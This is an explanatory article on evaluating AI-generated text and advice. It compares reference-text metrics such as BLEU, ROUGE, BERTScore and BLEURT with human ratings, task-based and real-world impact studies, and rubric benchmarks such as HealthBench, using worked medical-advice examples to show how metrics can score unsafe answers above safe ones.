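# Judging AI advice by its text or by its results: reference-text and task-based evaluation of generated language

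## What is being judged, and three ways to judge it

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by a computer. For decades its typical products were short reports based on tables of figures, such as weather forecasts, match reports and financial summaries. Today it includes the AI assistants that answer people in conversation. Anyone who builds such a system needs a way to tell a good text from a bad one. They can compare the text with one a person wrote for the same purpose, ask people what they think of it, or see what readers manage to do after reading it. Researchers tried the third method early on with generated instructions, where it is easy to check whether a machine works after someone has followed them. Advice from an AI assistant is a newer and less obvious case for this method.

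### Advice as generated text

In 1997 Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale defined natural language generation (NLG) as producing text from structured data, which would exclude an assistant's advice because it is written in reply to a person's message. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that definition but follows the broader modern usage, which includes translation, summaries and stories. Conversation was still treated separately because, as van Miltenburg and Lin explain in *Natural Language Generation* (2025), a dialogue system also had to understand the user and manage the exchange, so generation was only one of its components. These subfields now share much the same methods because large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then write in response to a prompt, have brought them together.

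But even under the old division of labour, the generation component produced the words that reached the user. Reiter no longer holds to the 1997 boundary, since in *NLG Evaluation* (2026) he picks out a study of chatbots answering health queries as a good example of how to evaluate NLG.

People ask these systems for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants said they consulted a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. The participants were heavy users (43% opened a chatbot several times a day), so the general public probably asks for such advice less often. In 972 of the 1,367 conversations that touched on law in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), the user wanted personal or practical guidance, most often about what they could or should do in their own situation. According to *Bowling with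 ChatGPT* (2026), users who treat ChatGPT as an adviser ask it about anything from finance and health to troubleshooting.

An instruction tells the reader how to reach a given goal, while advice also addresses which goal to pursue and whether to act at all. Someone whose washing machine will not drain might ask how to clear the filter, and an instruction would list the steps. If the drum bearings are also wearing out, they might ask whether the nine-year-old machine is worth repairing. The advice could be to repair it, replace it, or put up with the noise until spring. A single reply can both advise and instruct, by recommending a new machine and then explaining how to disconnect the old one.

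*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of advice-seeking conversations, uses a classifier to identify requests for advice. The classifier takes a user's first message and returns "yes" if the user wants help with a real personal decision, such as choosing between products, checking a choice already made or planning a trip. It returns "no" for commands like "translate this" and for how-to questions with no personal stake. This is close to the distinction between advice and instruction, but not identical, because the classifier goes by whether a personal decision is at stake. For example, a traveller who has settled on Lisbon and wants an itinerary counts as seeking advice, although the main goal is fixed.

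### Three families of evaluation

The blocked filter is the simpler case and is enough to show the methods. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) sort most evaluations of generated text into three groups.

The easiest method to repeat is measuring similarity to a reference text, which a person wrote for the same input. A repair engineer writes her own instructions for clearing the filter, and a formula called a reference-text metric scores the computer's version by how closely it resembles hers. Once she has written them, developers can score any number of systems without more human work and get the same result each time. But if the computer's version starts by telling the reader to put a towel down, and the engineer left that out because she does it from habit, the extra sentence can only lower the score.

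In a rating study, people read the instructions and score them, for example out of five for clarity and for accuracy, or they compare two versions and say which they prefer. Reiter and Belz trace the method in NLG to a 1997 study in which eight experts each rated 15 texts without knowing which ones a computer had written. By 2009 they thought ratings were probably the most popular method in the field.

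In task-based evaluation, people use the text. The evaluator gives the instructions to people with blocked machines, then records how many get the water out, how long they take and how many flood the kitchen. The outcome measure is whatever the evaluator records to show the text's effect. In one of the first such tests of an NLG system, Young (1999) counted the mistakes people made while following generated instructions. Other researchers have measured how much students learned from a tutoring program, or how far a persuasive text moved a house up a buyer's list.

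Tests of the "performance of the reader" vary widely, and they are more credible the more closely the task resembles the real one. Reiter and Belz give the example of BabyTalk, a University of Aberdeen project to generate written summaries of clinical data about babies in intensive care. The project's psychologists wanted to show doctors the summaries away from the ward, ask for a treatment decision and compare it with the correct one. The medical researchers wanted to use the system for half the babies on a ward and see whether outcomes such as mortality differed. The project could not ethically begin with the second study, because nobody yet had good evidence that the system worked. So it ran the first, in which the doctors could not look at the baby, a very important source of information in real care. Reiter and Belz hoped that the off-ward results would predict results on the ward, but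 they had no evidence that they would. They conceded that they might have learned about as much by simply asking doctors to rate the summaries' medical usefulness.

### The text, its writers and its readers

An older distinction groups these families into intrinsic evaluation, which judges the text itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which judges its effect on the people who use it. Similarity scores and ratings are intrinsic, and task-based tests are extrinsic. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), by Albert Gatt and Emiel Krahmer, illustrates the distinction with a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation would check whether a report is correct and readable, while an extrinsic one would check whether it helps the crew make adequate decisions.

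The terms owe much to Karen Sparck Jones, who applied them according to what the evaluator counted as part of the system. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Sparck Jones (1994) imagined a program that teaches house design to architecture students. If the "system" includes both the program and its students, then testing how fast the students learn is an intrinsic evaluation, because learning is the purpose of that larger system. Later writers mostly put the reader outside the system, as do the definitions above.

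Reiter and Belz also distinguish between measuring how closely a text matches what writers do, as reference-text metrics do, and measuring its effect on readers, as most evaluations with people do, including ratings. This distinction matters more for advice. Writers don't always produce what serves readers best, so a metric can be very good at identifying text that a person might have written and still be a poor guide to how useful the text is. This limitation comes from the reference texts rather than from automation, since a formula can also try to estimate a text's effect on readers. The Flesch readability score, an old example, does this using average sentence and word length.

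Ratings are intrinsic, but they fall on the readers' side of this second line. Researchers can therefore be tempted to use them as an easy substitute for measuring performance, a habit Belz (2009) criticized in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*. Researchers accepted a metric if its scores agreed with human ratings and blamed the metric if they didn't, so this "closed circle" could never show that the ratings were wrong. But ratings don't always match performance. Belz cites an experiment by Law and colleagues (2005) in which doctors rated graphs of patient data above written descriptions of the same data, but did better at diagnosis with the descriptions. Reiter and Belz interpret that result more cautiously, saying that the doctors may have preferred the less effective format, or that the test, which took place off the ward, may not have reflected real care well.

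### Changing habits since 1990

Reiter's 2026 review traces the field's evaluation practices through papers at its international conference. None of the 25 papers in 1990 contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. One team argued, without giving numbers, that its approach to grammar handled long-distance dependencies between words better and made grammars easier to build. By 2000, papers at the conference used human ratings, metrics and task-based tests, with no agreed standard.

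By 2010, reviewers in the wider field of language processing expected papers to report reference-text metrics, BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main conferences. Reiter writes that NLG researchers still insisted on human evaluation. Their resistance seems to have weakened since. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) compared papers from the NLG conference with papers from the generation track of the largest general conference and found the two groups similar. Most papers either had no human evaluation or did not check whether their metrics agreed with it.

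With the arrival of language models, Reiter argues, scoring a generated text by its resemblance to a person's text no longer makes sense if the generated text may well be better. Two replacements had spread by 2026. In one, called the model judge, a language model grades another model's output. In the other, experts annotate specific errors in a text instead of giving it a score out of five. Reiter also says that other disciplines, especially medicine, test these systems with their own methods and sometimes get different results. He presents his history as one participant's view, and he has long campaigned for more testing in real use.

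### How often anyone measures real-world impact

Reiter (2026), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, counts a paper as measuring impact only if it reports how a deployed system changed some figure that matters in practice, such as sales, hours worked or the number of smokers who quit. This is narrower than task-based evaluation. In one task-based test, clinicians listened to mock consultations with an actor and were timed as they corrected computer-written summaries. That test did not measure impact because the consultations were not real. A later study by Francesco Moramarco does count, because it timed 20 clinicians who used such a tool with real patients over seven months. It found that correcting a summary took 9% less time than writing one.

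Reiter began with the 122 papers in the industry track of one large 2024 conference, where impact studies seemed most likely to appear. He read every abstract, followed up the promising ones and found ten papers with impact data. He drew search terms from these, chiefly "A/B test" (showing different versions to different users at random) and "deployed". In March 2025 he searched for the terms in the titles and abstracts of the 105,850 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research in computational linguistics. The search returned 537 papers, and he found impact data in 41 of them. He added four industry papers that the search had missed, for a total of 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

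The 0.1% that others now quote is his estimate of the true share, within a range of 0.05% to 0.2%. He raised the figure because his search terms had missed four of the ten industry papers. Correcting the 41 for that miss rate alone would give about 68 papers, or 0.06%, so the published figure is somewhat high. However, it excludes purely qualitative studies, laboratory tests on readers and everything in medical journals. Even allowing for these exclusions, the share is tiny, and few of the papers concern advice. Of the 45 papers, 37 were A/B tests. Only 14 described the impact study in moderate detail, and most of those were about areas such as online shopping, advertising and customer service. One tested letters that advised people to stop smoking.

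Reiter offers several reasons why such studies are rare. Researchers and doctoral students have told him that nobody taught them how to do them. The studies are also slow and expensive, and they usually need a partner who can deploy the system. Companies can deploy systems more easily, which is consistent with 32 of the 45 papers coming from industry tracks. Reiter sees a deeper cause in a culture adopted from machine learning, where progress means beating other systems on a shared set of test data. Each deployed system has its own users, so there is no shared test set for comparing it with others. *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* (Antoine, 2026) similarly argues that researchers are drawn to problems they can easily score against a reference, and that work that is hard to score this way is harder to defend in print.

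By Reiter and Belz's account, the smoking trial cost £75,000 and took 20 months, and more typical task-based studies cost about £20,000 over six months. One of their rating studies took two months and needed no outside grant. But small task-based tests in the laboratory, in which people picked out an object from a generated description, cost less than £1,000 each. Belz was already objecting in 2009 that cost had become a routine excuse for not running such studies.

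The best evidence for the cultural explanation comes from teams that had already run a live test. One company's researchers tested their address-matching software on real deliveries, and delivery precision improved by 14.68%. Their paper describes the scores on test data carefully but gives the live trial a single paragraph.

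## Scoring advice against reference texts

Reference-text metrics range from simple word counts to neural networks trained on people's ratings. A single piece of medical advice can show where each kind goes wrong.

Suppose a patient asks about painkillers and a pharmacist writes this reply, which becomes the reference:

"Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine; call your pharmacist first."

Two assistants answer the same patient. Answer A repeats the pharmacist's warning without its first two words: "Take ibuprofen with this medicine; call your pharmacist first." Answer B is "Ask your pharmacist before you take any anti-inflammatory painkiller." Answer A recommends the drug the pharmacist warned against. Answer B is safe if the patient knows that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory.

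### Counting shared words

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, so "call your pharmacist" is a 3-gram. BLEU first calculates the precision for single words, which is the share of the generated text's words that also occur in the reference. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Each occurrence in the reference counts as a match only once, so if the reference contains "pharmacist" once, an answer that repeats it nine times gets credit for one.

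BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, which is the fourth root of their product. The precisions usually fall quickly from p₁ to p₄ because longer sequences are harder to match. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example translation with precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.2, whose geometric mean is about 0.42.

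Precision alone would favour very short texts, since the one-word answer "ibuprofen" has perfect precision for single words. The obvious remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the reference that the generated text covers. But recall is hard to define when several references put the same thing differently, because no good translation would contain all their words. BLEU has a brevity penalty (BP) instead, which compares the length of the generated text, c, with the length of the reference, r:

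BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If we ignore case and punctuation, the reference has 11 words and each answer has nine. Every word and sequence in A also occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. Only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to exp(1 − 11/9), or about 0.80. B shares three words with the reference ("your", "pharmacist" and "take") and one pair ("your pharmacist"), so p₁ is 3/9 and p₂ is 1/8. It shares no sequence of three words, so p₃, p₄ and the whole score are 0. Developers who score single sentences often use smoothing to avoid such zeros. One common method adds one to both the matches and the totals for sequences of two or more words, which would raise B to about 0.15 and leave A at 0.80.

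ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, is based on recall. In its simplest version, as Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defines it, the calculation is:

ROUGE-1 = (words of the reference that the generated text matches) ÷ (all words of the reference)

A scores 9/11, or 0.82, and B scores 3/11, or 0.27, so the dangerous answer scores much higher under both formulas. If A had kept "Do not" and lost "pharmacist first" from the end, both of its scores would have been the same, because "not" is only one word in eleven and counts no more than "your".

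Lin knew that counting n-grams can miss a reversal of meaning. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score for matching pairs of adjacent words, because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. Lin's alternative, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5. ROUGE-L penalizes words in the wrong order, but A's nine words are all in the right order, so its recall is still 9/11.

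BLEU can misjudge advice even over a whole test set. Judging it on one sentence is somewhat unfair, because its users normally add up the matches over the whole set, and Reiter and Belz warn against reading much into the score of a single text. Adding up helps when the errors are random, because lucky and unlucky matches tend to cancel out, but that doesn't happen here. If an assistant gave a thousand patients the pharmacist's exact words but dropped "Do not" for one of them, its BLEU score would be 0.9998. An assistant that always answered in the manner of B would score close to zero on a test set of any size.

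### Comparing meanings

Later metrics try to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second matches the reference in meaning.

Their metric uses BERT, a language model that represents each word as a long list of numbers (a vector). The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the generated text, and the average of these similarities is the recall. If x₁ to xₖ are the vectors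 of the reference's words and y₁ to yₘ those of the generated text, then:

Recall = (1/k) × the sum, over every xᵢ, of the highest cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision is the same calculation in the other direction, starting from the words of the generated text. The final score usually combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

B benefits from this because "ask" can now match "call" and "painkiller" can match "ibuprofen", so its score no longer depends on three shared words. But A also scores very well, because nine of the reference's eleven words have an obvious match in A, and the other two, "do" and "not", match whatever is nearest. The missing "not" may slightly shift the vectors of the words around it, since they depend on context, but A probably still scores higher than B.

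Zhang and colleagues' option to weight words by rarity could make matters worse. They offer it because rare words are often better indicators of whether two sentences match. Each word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "not" occurs in 50 of 100 pieces of medical advice and "ibuprofen" in one, "ibuprofen" gets more than six times the weight of "not". This is sensible for most texts, but safety advice is full of "not", "never" and "unless", and those common words are often the ones a patient most needs to read.

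### Learning from people's ratings

The other approach is to train a metric to predict the ratings that people would give. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) starts from BERT and adds a final layer that turns BERT's representation of the reference sentence and the generated one into a single number. It trains the whole network on a few thousand human-rated examples to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

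A few thousand ratings are not many, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on artificial examples. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by replacing some words with words predicted by BERT, translating some sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. The network then learned to predict several properties of each pair, including its BLEU score and whether the original sentence implied or contradicted the altered one.

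This is the first of these methods that offers a real way to penalise the error in A. "Take ibuprofen with this medicine" contradicts the reference, and the network was trained to detect contradictions and missing words. How much this lowers A's score depends on the ratings used in the final stage of training. The translation ratings were of news text, where raters may not have treated a missing "not" as a risk to someone's health.

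*COMET* (2020) takes this further for translation by also reading the source, the sentence that the system had to translate. According to *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), a multilingual model turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and pools them into one vector for each text. A network then uses these to produce a score. One version predicts the rating directly, while another learns to rank translations. Training the ranking version moves good translations closer to the reference and pushes poor ones away, as *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) explains. Related methods judge the translation from the source, without a reference.

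The source text is very useful for scoring a translation, because it contains everything the translation should say. The equivalent for advice is the patient's question, but a question about painkillers does not contain the warning about ibuprofen. A metric that used only the question and the answer would need some pharmacology built into it.

The newer metrics agree with people's ratings much better than BLEU does. Sellam and colleagues compared the metrics on single sentences from seven language pairs in a 2017 translation competition. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two methods rank the sentences in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. BLEU averaged 0.32, the best version of BERTScore 0.58 and BLEURT 0.63. On the noisier ratings from 2018, the figures were 0.23, 0.33 and 0.36. The improvement isn't universal. When Zhang and colleagues compared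 whole systems that translated Turkish into English, BLEU's correlation with people's judgements was 0.66 and BERTScore's was 0.50, although with only five systems, one odd result can change the figure a lot.

None of this solves the problem with B, because B's advice is different from the reference. It does not forbid ibuprofen, and it covers painkillers that the pharmacist never mentioned. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would mark B down for these differences, although a patient who followed B would be safe. Likewise, if the reference advice is to repair the nine-year-old washing machine, "replace it" is a poor match, even if both are reasonable.

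Adding more references has limited benefit because BLEU counts matches with any of them. Suppose a developer wrote one reference recommending repair and another recommending replacement. An answer that combined the first half of one with the second half of the other would score very well, even though it would tell the owner both to fit new bearings and to throw the machine away.

### Weather forecasts and the people who read them

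Reiter and Belz tested whether scores from the older metrics match readers' judgments, using short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, such as "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE". Several programs could write these from the same data. One, SumTime, was a rule-based system whose drafts meteorologists had edited and sent to customers.

In the first experiment, all the programs took their content from forecasts that professionals had written, so only the wording differed. Nine experienced forecast readers and 21 people with no such experience gave each text a single score from 0 to 5. Three meteorologists wrote the references by rewriting the professionals' forecasts, correcting them as they saw fit.

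This choice of references distorted the results. The original forecasts scored highest on every metric, with a BLEU score of 0.95, because the references were edited copies of them. The experts ranked the original forecasts third, behind two of the programs. With these forecasts included, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. When Reiter and Belz left them out, only NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rare n-grams more weight, correlated significantly, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.89 for the others.

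The second experiment is more relevant to advice, because two programs selected the content as well as the wording. Fourteen new experts saw the raw data and rated clarity and accuracy separately on seven-point scales. This time the meteorologists wrote the references from the data, without seeing the original forecasts.

| Source of the text | Accuracy | Clarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime, choosing its own content | 5.07 | 5.04 | 0.187 |
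| A forecaster's flowchart, choosing its own content | 4.46 | 4.04 | 0.106 |
| Statistical program, most likely wording | 4.32 | 4.79 | 0.244 |
| Professional forecasters | 4.11 | 4.50 | 0.227 |
| SumTime's wording, forecasters' content | 3.96 | 4.61 | 0.281 |
| Statistical program, likelier wordings chosen more often | 3.89 | 4.54 | 0.221 |
| Statistical program, random wording | 3.79 | 3.64 | 0.162 |

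The experts rated SumTime the most accurate of the seven kinds of text, but it came fifth on BLEU. The flowchart came second for accuracy and last on BLEU. Across all seven, BLEU's correlation with accuracy was −0.28, and the correlations for the other four metrics ranged from −0.12 to −0.38. None was significant, so the scores were no guide to accuracy, but these results don't show that higher scores mean less accurate texts.

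The metrics did better on clarity. NIST correlated with clarity at 0.70 across all seven kinds of text. Among the five that shared the forecasters' content, the correlation was 0.96 for NIST and 0.86 for BLEU. Reiter and Belz concluded that developers could cautiously use such metrics, alongside human evaluation, to estimate the quality of the language, but should not use them to judge content.

The two texts that did best on accuracy were the only ones whose content a forecaster had not selected. This may be part of the reason for their low BLEU scores, since a program that chooses what to mention will use different words from a person who chose differently. An assistant giving advice also chooses what to mention in every reply.

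Even the result on clarity is fragile. The correlations rest on seven data points at most, and Reiter and Belz used a lenient significance test with no correction for trying several metrics. They say none of the correlations would have been significant under a strict test. Wind forecasts also have a tiny vocabulary and almost no grammar. A 2005 study of computer-generated paraphrases by Stent, Marge and Singhai found roughly the opposite pattern, with metrics tracking how well the paraphrases preserved meaning but not how fluent they were. Reiter and Belz suspect this was because the only reference was the original sentence, so a high score mostly meant the program had changed very little.

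The people who used the forecasts also cared more about accuracy than ease of reading. In an earlier evaluation of SumTime, readers judged which of two forecasts was easier to read, more accurate and more appropriate overall. When one was easier to read and the other more accurate, they preferred the more accurate one in 55% of cases and the easier one in 18%.

### Scores and what readers manage to do

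These studies compare one opinion of a text with another, since a rating is only what a reader thinks. Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, compared metrics with task performance. They used 15 systems from a competition in which each system had to describe one object among several so that a person could pick it out. Given pictures of furniture, for example, a system had to decide whether to mention a chair's colour, size or orientation. A simple converter then turned its choices into words.

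In two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials, Belz and Gatt measured how quickly and accurately people clicked on the picture that matched a description. In the second, participants read the description first and called up the pictures when they were ready, so reading and search could be timed separately. Belz and Gatt compared these times and the error rates with eight measures of how similar the descriptions were to ones people had written, including BLEU, NIST and two versions of ROUGE.

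No measure of similarity predicted better performance. BLEU's correlation was 0.04 with search time and −0.08 with errors. The only significant correlation was between NIST and reading time, at 0.54, meaning that systems with higher NIST scores tended to have slower readers. The system with the highest BLEU score, 0.52, also had the longest reading and search times. Most of the similarity measures agreed strongly with one another, so a developer who checked one against another would have been falsely reassured.

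The result for errors is weaker than the result for speed. People rarely clicked on the wrong picture, and error rates did not differ significantly between systems, so there was little for any metric to predict. Reading and search times did differ significantly. Picking out a chair is far simpler than acting on advice, and it has one right answer, which should make it a favourable case for comparison with a reference.

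Very few other studies have compared metric scores with task performance. Reiter and Belz mention a 2005 study by Dorr and colleagues, which found only a very weak correlation between ROUGE scores and how well people performed a task using summaries. Reiter and Belz knew of no such comparison in machine translation, the field that relied most on BLEU.

Reiter collected the evidence more systematically in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018). He searched titles in the ACL Anthology in June 2017 and kept studies that compared BLEU with human evaluation on at least five systems or texts. This gave him 284 correlations from 34 papers.

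Reiter took his standard for how strong a correlation had to be from medicine, where researchers often measure a substitute for the outcome they care about. A trial of an HIV drug, for example, may measure the amount of virus in the blood because waiting to see who lives longer takes years. A German institute that assesses treatments takes such substitutes seriously only if reliable studies show a medium or high correlation with the real outcome. Reiter used the corresponding thresholds, 0.70 for medium and 0.85 for high.

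Most of BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were medium or high for whole translation systems. They were poor for individual translations, and for natural language generation they were poor for both systems and individual texts. This counts against scoring advice with BLEU, since advice is closer to natural language generation than to translation and usually matters one reply at a time.

The results also varied for no obvious reason. An annual competition had compared BLEU with people's rankings of English and German news translations for ten years. For translation into English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For translation into German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. The competition changed its type of correlation in 2014, but the earlier figures vary just as much. A developer who found a good correlation one year could not assume it would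 hold the next, even for the same languages and kind of text.

Only one of the 34 papers, by Belz and Gatt, compared BLEU scores for whole systems with the outcome of a task. None measured the effect on people who used a system in their own work or lives. Reiter therefore supports using BLEU for its original purpose, as a quick way for translation developers to discard bad ideas, but not as the main evidence that a system works.

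The newer metrics have not closed this gap. Their developers also judged them by how well they agreed with ratings, mostly of news translations. BERTScore does not learn from ratings directly, but Zhang and colleagues used rated translations to choose which layer of each language model to take the vectors from. Better agreement with ratings is useful, but it is not evidence that patients will take the right tablets.

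### Where a reference is still useful

Reference texts remain attractive because the alternatives take so much time. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of the summaries at one conference would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Few teams have time to do that once, let alone after every change to their system.

Metrics are good at catching regressions, which are changes that accidentally make a system worse. If an assistant's score on the same 500 questions falls from 0.41 to 0.29 overnight, something has probably broken, and the developer can look at the answers to find out what. This works even if the score is an inaccurate measure of quality, because it only has to change when the answers do. But a small fall, or none, proves little, as the example of the thousand patients showed.

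Ratings also depend on who gives them, a problem that metrics avoid. In the first forecast experiment, one expert's ratings averaged 4.17, compared with 3.06 for all the experts. That expert was assigned four texts from one program and only one from another, which may have raised the first program's score. In a small test with a few colleagues as raters, one generous rater can decide the result.

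Reference texts can take a long time to write. Reiter and Belz estimated that an experienced clinician would need several hours to write one summary of a baby's data, and two to three months to write a hundred. That effort is easier to justify when many teams will share the texts, and it is unnecessary if suitable ones already exist.

Reference texts work best when few answers are acceptable. In language generation, this is true of the component that turns a fixed plan into grammatical sentences, because someone has already chosen the content and often the vocabulary. Some advice has a similarly narrow answer, such as how long a motorist has to appeal against a fine. Even then, the comparison needs to focus on the deciding fact. If the reference is "You have 28 days to appeal" and the assistant writes "You have 14 days to appeal", five of the six words match, but the motorist thinks the deadline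 is two weeks too early. Checking only the number would catch the error, and would also accept "four weeks" if the developer had allowed for it.

### When the answer may be better than the reference

Reiter objects to reference texts because a language model may write better than a person. His objection applies to all these methods. A copy of the reference already gets full marks, so a better text can't score higher and may score lower.

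Suppose the medicine is a blood thinner, and a third assistant gives the pharmacist's advice with a reason: "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine: the combination can cause bleeding. Call your pharmacist first." Many patients would find this more useful than the original. But the five extra words match nothing in the reference and break up the matching sequences around them, so the answer's BLEU score is about 0.53, below the 0.80 for the answer that tells the patient to take ibuprofen. ROUGE-1 recall does not penalize additions, so the answer scores a perfect 1, and it would score the same if the extra words were false.

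The mismatch between reference-text scores and expert ratings predates language models. In the second forecast experiment, the experts rated SumTime's texts as significantly more accurate than the professional forecasters' texts, 5.07 against 4.11. The SumTime texts' BLEU score was lower, though, at 0.187 against 0.227. Reiter and Belz had already cautioned that a method for judging poor translations might not work on texts of human quality.

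Metrics trained on ratings are less tied to the reference's wording, but they can become outdated as systems improve. Sellam and colleagues point out that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. They designed BLEURT's artificial training examples partly to make it more robust to such changes. The gap between today's assistants and the systems whose translations BLEURT was trained on is much larger than the gap between the systems of 2015 and 2019.

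Language models have also made the older metrics much less useful. The forecast study found them somewhat useful for judging clarity, but, as Reiter notes, texts from language models are almost always fluent and readable. Evaluators now need to check whether a text is accurate, includes everything important and suits the situation. These are questions of content, which the same study found the metrics useless for judging. Reiter adds that models learn from the internet and may have memorised published test data. A close match with a public reference could therefore mean only that the reference was in the model's training data, which is one reason some researchers now keep their test data private.

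The objection is strongest where the reference serves as a model answer to imitate. A person's text can also serve as a source of points to check, as in the pyramid method, which summarisation researchers were using by 2008. Judges break the reference summaries into units of content, then look for each unit in the generated summary, however it is worded. The pharmacist's reply has two units, to avoid ibuprofen and to call the pharmacist first. The third assistant's answer contains both and loses no credit for giving a reason. A and B contain one each, so the dangerous answer no longer scores higher than the safe one. It still scores the same, because the method counts the points an answer includes and doesn't deduct for contradicting one. A rubric can add that deduction.

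## Grading the advice by experts, rubrics and model judges

Evaluators of open-ended advice now mostly rely on experts instead of comparing answers with a reference text. The experts either mark what is wrong with each answer or write a rubric, a list of criteria with points that anyone can apply to any answer. The grader is often a model judge rather than a person. Without a reference text, an answer can score higher than one the expert would have written. But evaluators still judge only the text, and don't record what the patient did after reading it.

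### How a rubric produces a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large set of health conversations with a separate rubric for each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

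Score = (points of all the criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of all the positive points available)

A result below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a physician writes this rubric for the patient who takes a blood thinner and asks about painkillers:

- +10: warns against taking ibuprofen
- +5: refers the patient to a pharmacist
- +3: explains the risk of bleeding
- −8: recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller

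The positive points add up to 18. Answer A, which told the patient to take ibuprofen and call the pharmacist, gets 5 − 8 = −3 points and so scores 0. Answer B, which told the patient to ask the pharmacist before taking any anti-inflammatory, gets 5 points and scores 5/18, or 0.28. The rubric ranks the safe answer first, which BLEU and ROUGE did not.

But suppose another assistant writes: "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine. Naproxen is fine, and your pharmacist can answer any other questions." Naproxen is also an anti-inflammatory and raises the risk of bleeding too. This answer meets the criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, so it scores 7/18, or 0.39. It scores higher than B even though a patient who followed it might end up in hospital, while B's advice is safe. Even if the penalty were −10, the largest HealthBench allows, the two answers would score the same.

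The more criteria a rubric has, the less the dangerous sentence lowers the score. If the physician added 32 points for useful extras, such as the signs of bleeding to watch for, an answer that earned them all and still recommended naproxen would score 39/50, or 0.78. Averaging over a whole test shrinks the effect further. If an assistant scored 15/18 on each of a thousand such questions, adding the line about naproxen to ten of its answers would lower its average from 0.833 to 0.829.

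Giving safety somewhat more weight doesn't help much. In the rubric of *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), medical safety and numerical accuracy count 1.25 times as much as the other criteria. Removing the extra weight changed the average answer's score by only 0.009 on a scale that runs to 2. The same rubric has a better safeguard. Judges record critical failures separately, so they stay visible even when the average is good. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, is stricter and sets the whole score to zero for any critical error. The naproxen answer would score zero under this rule, but so would a good answer if the grader mistakenly found a critical error in it.

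Outside medicine, *MoReBench* (2025) grades moral reasoning with weights from −3 to +3. An error that makes the answer actively harmful is worth −3, so a single critically important merit, worth +3, cancels it.

A physician writing a rubric can heavily penalise a particular danger they foresee, even when the score is an ordinary sum of points. Ravichandran and colleagues, testing their own company's medical assistant, give the example of a clinician whose patient has haemophilia, is bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for emergency help in the first two sentences, and deducts 10 for not mentioning it at all. It also gives 7 points for fluids and 8 for the exact dose of clotting factor. The assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never mentioned emergency help. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out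 of 25, which the scoring rule raises to 0.

### HealthBench scores in 2026

OpenAI now recommends a newer version, HealthBench Professional, for comparing the best models. It covers questions from clinicians and has 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's new flagship model scores 64.7 out of 100 on this version, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the original HealthBench the two are closer, at 58.3 and 57.0. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, which means the remaining gaps between their scores may come more from noise than from differences in quality. On a subset of conversations with criteria that physicians agreed on, five OpenAI models all scored between 95.1 and 95.6.

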